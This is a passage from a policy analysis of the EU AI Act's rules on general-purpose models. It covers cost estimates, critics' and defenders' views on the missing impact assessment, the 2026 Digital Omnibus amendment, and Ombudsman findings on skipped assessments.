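The €5 million is higher than the published estimates suggest. Two full assessments a year, at just under €1 million each, would use up less than half of it, and the rest would have to cover security, reports and management. The table changes one assumption at a time:

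| Assumption changed | Yearly cost | Reduction needed in the yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | €75 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| 5 companies instead of 15 | €25 million | 0.25 |
| €825,000 per company (Brundage's three staff) | €12 million | 0.12 |
| €20 million per company | €300 million | 3 |
| Add 100 AI Office staff at €150,000 each | €90 million | 0.9 |
| Add one month's delay per company each year | €324 million | 3.2 |
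| Disaster costing €1 billion | €75 million | 7.5 |
| Disaster costing €100 billion | €75 million | 0.075 |

The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100 people at the AI Office, which taxpayers would fund. The table's row on delay uses The Future Society's figure of about €2 billion for the investment in a 10^26 FLOP model. At a return of 10 per cent a year, each month of delay costs about €17 million, more than three times the assumed compliance cost. The result therefore depends more on whether evaluations delay releases than on how much evaluators earn, but none of the published estimates includes delay.

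The number of companies is the best-known input, probably to within a factor of three. The cost per company is much less certain, and the size of the disaster could vary by a factor of a hundred or more. The least-known input is how much the rules reduce the chance of disaster, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of it.

If the yearly chance of a €10 billion disaster were only 0.5 per cent without the rules, the expected loss would be €50 million a year, so rules costing €75 million a year would cost more than they saved even if they prevented every disaster. On these numbers, someone who thinks such disasters are very unlikely and would not cost much more than €10 billion should reject the stricter tier. Someone who puts the chance at several per cent a year might accept it with only modest confidence that evaluations work.

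The costs and benefits of the rules both depend on how much of the required work companies would have done anyway. If they would have done nearly all of it, as Brundage's estimate implies, the rules cost little but also prevent little harm. Any benefit would have to come from measures that companies would otherwise skip, or from stopping companies from dropping their own safeguards when a competitor gets ahead. Supporters and opponents alike should count existing safety work in both the costs and the benefits of the rules, or in neither.

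## The dispute over legislating without a cost analysis, 2024–2026

Some critics of the missing assessment object that Parliament and the Council added major new rules without studying their effects. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, objects to the Act's substance, arguing that it ignores the benefits of AI and rests on thin evidence. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, blames alarm and time pressure for the general-purpose rules.

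### Whether the institutions broke their own rules

The general-purpose rules were substantial amendments in any ordinary sense, since they added a chapter to the Act, placed direct duties on a new group of companies and came with their own fines. But under the 2016 agreement, Parliament and the Council assess such amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. Neither appears to have explained publicly why it did not carry out an assessment, and the agreement did not require them to, so an accusation that they broke it would probably fail.

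Ebers points to a higher legal standard. A protocol to the EU treaties requires draft laws to be justified as proportionate, and any burden on businesses, authorities and citizens to be as small as possible and in keeping with the law's aim. EU courts also ask whether legislators chose the least onerous of the suitable measures. The institutions must therefore be able to defend the burden they impose, though the protocol does not prescribe a particular kind of study. The negotiators could point out that they had removed most of the duties Parliament had proposed for models below the threshold. The threshold itself would be harder to defend, because they published neither a reason for it nor an estimate of its cost.

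Parliament had the means to do such work. In 2024 it produced a complementary impact assessment of the AI Liability Directive, a separate Commission proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI. That study added to the Commission's analysis of its own proposal, whereas in 2023 Parliament would have been examining its own amendments. Even so, a lack of expertise does not convincingly explain the earlier omission. The Commission later withdrew the directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new liability rules.

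### Ebers on benefits and evidence

The EU describes the Act as risk-based, with stricter rules for higher risks. Ebers argues that such a law has to weigh a technology's risks against its benefits, including what society loses by using it too little. He also argues that legislators should base their risk categories on evidence and a clear method. In his view, the Act falls short on both counts.

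He uses medical AI to illustrate the first problem. Some systems that nobody can fully explain are considerably more accurate than transparent ones. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh the risk of this opacity, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does.

The general-purpose rules have a similar gap. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is less capable than the leading ones, but not that it does more good than harm. This can be defended on the grounds that a company already has good reason to count the benefits its customers pay for, but suffers only part of the harm if somebody uses its model to attack a power grid. A law that focuses on harm can correct that imbalance. This defence is weaker for benefits that nobody pays the company for, such as a scientific discovery that others can use freely. Legislators also still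 need to consider benefits when they decide how strict the law should be.

Ebers criticises both the Commission and the co-legislators for their use of evidence. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, yet it relied heavily on public consultations instead of conducting practical studies of particular uses. He also notes that the reported number of participants was inconsistent and that the questionnaires contained closed questions and suggested answers. Parliament and the Council then added prohibited practices and high-risk uses with little or no justification.

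If he is right, the assessed and unassessed parts of the Act differ less than one might expect. The 2021 assessment gave legislators an estimated cost per high-risk system and a comparison of five options. They never had either for general-purpose models. But the assessment gave them little measured evidence about which uses of AI were most dangerous.

Ebers also regards the 10^25 threshold as a political compromise with no empirical basis. The published negotiating texts support him on the lack of evidence, but his political explanation is less well supported. He writes that France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold. Neither company had a known model above it in December 2023, but negotiators had just lowered the threshold from 10^26, which would have protected both companies better. Epoch AI later estimated that Mistral Large was slightly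 above 10^25.

Some of his other objections are out of date. For example, he complained that providers had no guidance on what counts as a systemic risk, but he wrote before the code of practice came out. The code names four risks that providers in the stricter tier must cover in every assessment.

### Mazzini on alarm and haste

Mazzini, who left the Commission in July 2024, told the Zurich newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025 that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. According to an English summary of the interview in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, the arrival of ChatGPT encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios", and politicians whose mandates ended in spring 2024 wanted to show voters quickly that they were regulating AI. They attached a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate, more careful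 process.

The dates support only part of this. Governments had been drafting rules for general-purpose AI since November 2021, and their ambassadors agreed on a version 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alarm about ChatGPT therefore can't explain why the Council wanted to regulate general-purpose AI developers at all.

Concern about catastrophic risks may help to explain why Parliament went so much further in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Parliament's draft on foundation models followed in April. But most of the duties Parliament adopted in June concerned documentation, data quality, energy use and other matters that have little to do with catastrophe. The concern is more visible in the stricter tier, which came later.

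There is stronger evidence that the negotiators were rushed. In the last days of the negotiation, they changed the threshold by a factor of ten without publishing a reason, and they settled the general-purpose rules during a 22-hour session. With six more months, they could have asked for figures, though they might not have done so.

Mazzini makes a related complaint to Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview for a venture capital firm. He says that Parliament and the Council "kept adding" to the law instead of refining it. That fairly describes Parliament's position in June 2023, but it fits the December deal less well, because the negotiators dropped or narrowed most of the duties Parliament had proposed.

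Mazzini (2025), in *EU AI Act*, slides for a talk in Switzerland, lists acting on "proper evidence" among his original aims. He calls the general-purpose rules vague and says that they left essential details to the code of practice. He is comparing his own draft with others' changes to it, so he has an interest in the contrast. By his count, the Act gave the Commission more than 70 follow-up tasks. Those on general-purpose models had already led to a code of over 50 pages, guidelines of 35 pages and a 13-page document on training summaries. Companies therefore had about 100 pages of explanation to read for duties that fill six articles and three annexes. Reading them is a compliance cost that neither The Future Society nor Stanford's researchers could have included in 2023.

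In the second part of the interview, Spence also records Mazzini admitting that, for the Act as a whole, the question of whether companies might leave Europe came up more "in passing than in strategy". The dominant view was that people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. The executives who signed the open letter of June 2023 were raising a question that had received little attention even while the Commission was preparing the proposal that did have an impact assessment.

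He told the Zurich newspaper that he now doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all, and that closing specific legal gaps would have been better. But he told Spence that he still believed in regulating AI and would start sector by sector. His account of what went wrong in 2023 does not depend on either view.

In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, an article for the think tank ECIPE, Erixon agrees with many of Mazzini's criticisms but doubts that the general-purpose rules are the main problem. He sees serious faults in the Act's basic legal concepts too. He also criticises the assessment the Commission did carry out, saying that the analyses behind the original proposal contained very little about how the Act would work alongside other EU laws on data, products and consumers.

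### What the defenders say about preparation

Another complaint is that the Act was out of date before it was finished. Nick Clegg, formerly head of global affairs at Meta, called it a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). Uuk had answered this kind of criticism two months earlier, arguing that respondents to a public consultation spotted the gap in August 2021 and that the institutions then spent more than two years filling it. He thinks a legislature should respond this way when technology changes during a negotiation.

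He is right about the duties that apply to every provider. In the Slovenian, French and Czech drafts, governments considered who should be responsible for a general-purpose system and changed their answer each time.

The Commission first proposed a stricter tier in October 2023. Uuk describes Parliament's June 2023 text as a tiered regime, but its Article 28b had no tiers. The institutions had therefore discussed the stricter tier for about two months, although they had discussed general-purpose AI for more than two years.

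Uuk's chronology also makes the missing assessment harder to excuse. If the institutions knew about the gap in 2021, they had time to commission a study before ChatGPT raised the political stakes. Mazzini's account is kinder to them in this respect, since it at least offers time pressure as a reason. Uuk does not discuss costs or impact assessments in his article. (His employer, the Future of Life Institute, also organised the pause letter that features in the accounts of alarm.)

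Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, defends the Act as the product of substantial preparatory work. The Commission had consulted widely and revised its impact assessment after a negative first opinion. Even if the consultation had the weaknesses Ebers describes, few critics would call this preparation careless. But it covered the uses of AI, not the cost of evaluating and securing a frontier model.

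Political negotiation is also a form of scrutiny. Through it, negotiators recognized the problem of small firms that depend on a larger developer's model, and they spared most developers the heaviest duties. Negotiation is less reliable at identifying costs to companies that aren't represented, or benefits that nobody is lobbying for.

### Correcting the rules afterwards

Uuk also argues that the Act can adapt. The code of practice lets the Commission update what it expects of providers without amending the Act. The AI Office had more than 125 staff by July 2026, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it on classifying models and can alert it to new risks. Panel members are not allowed to have ties to AI providers.

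Ebers, though a critic of the Act, agrees with much of this. He argues that the Commission can repair many faults through guidelines, codes and delegated acts, for example by replacing the compute threshold or supplementing it with benchmarks based on real-world evidence. If faults are easy to correct later, legislators have less need to foresee them.

The drafting of the code supports this argument. After outsiders pointed out that even large companies could hardly have met a staffing target, the drafters removed it. The Commission can move the threshold or change the criteria for designating a model, and the code can make a duty lighter or heavier in practice. But only Parliament and the Council can abolish the duties to evaluate models, mitigate risks, report incidents and protect against theft.

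The Commission also needs to know when the rules need correcting. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) argues that the law needs built-in ways to track its good and bad effects and adjust in response. An impact assessment is useful partly because it gives later evaluators a baseline. The general-purpose rules had no impact assessment of their own, so their evaluators will have to reconstruct what the negotiators expected.

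Without such a starting point, arguments about the Act are already hard to settle. Silicon Continent notes that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three, and argues that the Act seems designed to widen the gap. The general-purpose duties did not apply until August 2025, so complying with them can't have caused the difference. Fear of the coming rules might have discouraged some investors, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap, if any, came from that fear rather than from Europe's shortage of capital or computing power.

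Politics can also hinder correction because, according to the same article, revising a complex law means asking the people who fought over its exact wording to admit that they were wrong. The Commission still had not changed the threshold by early December 2026, but the EU did reopen other parts of the Act within two years of adopting it.

### Measuring rare disasters

Another defence is that no assessment in 2023 could have credibly quantified the harms that worried legislators most. Ebers's own distinction between risk and uncertainty supports this, since only a risk has a probability that can be estimated from data. Nobody had a record of past cases from which to calculate how often an AI model would help terrorists make a biological weapon, or how often one would escape human control.

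This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the benefits of the stricter tier, but it doesn't explain why the institutions published no estimate of the costs. The number of companies, the size of their testing teams and the price of outside evaluations could all be roughly estimated in 2023, and The Future Society made some of these estimates.

Analysts can also compare options without knowing the probability of a disaster. If a voluntary code would have led the same companies to run the same tests as a binding duty, at lower cost, it would have been the better choice whether the yearly chance of disaster was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If analysts expected companies to abandon the code under competitive pressure, they could ask how much extra protection the binding duty would have to provide to justify its cost. EU impact assessments allow this kind of reasoning because officials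 can describe in words the effects they can't quantify.

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, suggested relying more on later evaluation. In a speech that Silicon Continent quotes, he called for the EU to suspend the next phase of the Act, on high-risk systems, until it better understood the drawbacks. He wanted regulators to judge models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. That approach suits frequent, limited harms, such as errors in screening job applicants, because authorities can count them and adjust the rules. With rare catastrophes, regulators who wait for demonstrated harm could end up acting only after the first disaster. Testing a model's capabilities gives earlier warning, but somebody has to require the tests or persuade companies to run them.

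### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026. It mainly postponed the high-risk requirements. The European Parliament and Council left Articles 51 to 55 as they were, so the threshold and the duties of general-purpose AI providers did not change.

The amendment does affect some of the same companies in other ways. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and an AI system based on it, the AI Office alone now enforces the Act's rules on that system, except in areas such as regulated products and policing. If the company has broken those rules, the office can recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement. The amendment also makes the Commission responsible for judging whether a code of practice covers the duties of general-purpose providers, after considering the opinion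 of national representatives on the AI Board.

This time, nine civil society groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, complained that the Commission had provided no "robust impact assessment" (EDRi, *The AI Omnibus*, 2026). They said it had relied heavily on "reality checks", meetings where companies described their difficulties with the rules, and had made too little use of the Act's advisory forum. They also criticised the new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They accepted that the harms were real, but thought the institutions had rushed the bans and used the wrong process, since the Act had its own review procedure.

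According to EDRi, the Commission presented the omnibus as a technical simplification of limited scope. It justified delaying the high-risk rules by saying that standards and guidance were missing and that companies and authorities were not ready. The groups replied that the Commission should have supplied the guidance and resources instead of reopening the law.

The Commission's reasons are convincing for some of the changes. A simpler documentation form for small firms hardly needs a long study of alternatives. The delay to the high-risk rules also had to take effect before 2 August 2026, when those rules were due to apply, and the amendment entered into force only six days earlier. If the Commission had spent a year on an assessment, the rules would have started to apply without the standards that companies needed to follow them.

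They are less convincing for the decision to take AI in machinery largely out of the Act's high-risk regime and regulate it under machinery law. The Commission had a real choice there, and the decision could affect the safety of people who work alongside the machines. The length of the delay was also a choice. A postponement saves companies money but exposes the public for longer to AI systems without the planned safeguards, and an assessment would have compared the two effects.

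The nine groups wanted Parliament to reject the omnibus altogether, so a good assessment might not have changed their minds. The same was true of Bitkom in 2022, when it opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act. Employers had asked for an assessment when the Council was adding duties, and rights groups complained that there was none when the EU was delaying them. Both expected to lose from the change, which is a reason to read their predictions with care, but people who expect to lose from a law are also the most likely to notice drawbacks that its drafters have missed.

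The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, written during the final negotiations, concluded that it was too late for a proper assessment of the AI amendment. It noted that parliamentary committees could still request one for the most relevant amendments to the Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal on data and cybersecurity. Parliament had the same option for its foundation-model rules in 2023.

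### The Ombudsman on urgent proposals

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, examined three cases involving four other proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent and published without an impact assessment. One proposal concerned companies' duties to check their supply chains for harm to people and the environment, two concerned migrant smuggling, and one farm policy.

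The Commission argued that its "Better Regulation" guidelines, the internal rules that call for impact assessments, were not legally binding and allowed exceptions in urgent cases. It also said it had gathered enough evidence by other means. For the farm proposal, it cited protests across Europe, some of them violent, and the fact that Parliament and the Council had passed the law in under two months.

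The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) found maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission must sometimes act fast, but objected that it had interpreted urgency so broadly that almost anything could qualify if the Commission's leaders called it urgent. For the supply-chain proposal, the only record of the decision to skip the assessment was an email that gave no reason. In the migration and farm cases, the Commission could not produce a written decision.

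When the Commission skips a required assessment because of urgency, its guidelines call for a shorter "analytical document" within three months, setting out the evidence and the estimated costs. In the farm case, the document took more than nine months and appeared seven months after the law was enacted. The Commission could realistically have produced such a document for the general-purpose rules. A three-month deadline counted from Parliament's vote in June 2023 would have fallen in mid-September, before the negotiators began serious work on foundation models.

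The Ombudsman's findings apply only indirectly to the general-purpose rules. She relied on the principle that an authority must give good reasons for departing from its own published rules. The Commission had such rules, but Parliament and the Council had agreed to assess their amendments only when they saw fit, so they had much less to depart from. The Ombudsman also declined to judge whether the evidence behind the four proposals was good enough, and left that mainly to the co-legislators.

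The Commission replied in February 2026. That June, the European Ombudsman (2026) called the response constructive overall but too general, and closed the cases.

### How often the EU assesses its laws

The AI Act's proposal was better prepared than many. A Council of the EU report found that an average of 48 per cent of legislative proposals since 2014 had come with an impact assessment. The share has been lower under the Commission that took office in December 2024. Parliament's research service counted 18 assessments for 80 proposals. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, cited the service's work in its *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (2026) as evidence that the Commission was neglecting its own rules. The Danish parliament, the Folketing (2026), separately counted what it considered the most important proposals. RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that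 scrutinise regulation, looked at the first six omnibus packages of 2025, which covered more than 50 existing laws.

| Who counted | What they counted | With an impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the EU | Legislative proposals since 2014 | 48% on average |
| Parliament's research service | 80 proposals since December 2024 | 18 (22.5%) |
| Folketing | 64 important proposals over 14 months | 14 (21.9%) |
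| RegWatchEurope | The first six omnibus packages | None |

The second and third counts probably overlap, so they are not independent confirmation of each other. The guidelines require an assessment only if a proposal is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has real options to choose from, which excludes many routine measures. The Danish figure is more worrying because it leaves out minor proposals.

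These figures describe what the Commission did before sending a proposal to Parliament and the Council, so the AI Act would count as a law with an impact assessment, although its general-purpose rules had none. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for substantial amendments, so it is unclear whether the Act's treatment was typical.

The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that a communication it had adopted on 28 April looked at how to make impact assessments "more systematic and more proportionate". More than 60 civil society groups, trade unions and academics warned that the Commission's planned changes to its guidelines would instead make assessments easier to skip. In a reply published by The Good Lobby, a Commission director promised more assessments rather than fewer. The guidelines govern the Commission's own work, so even strict guidelines would leave Parliament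 and the Council free to decide whether to assess their amendments.
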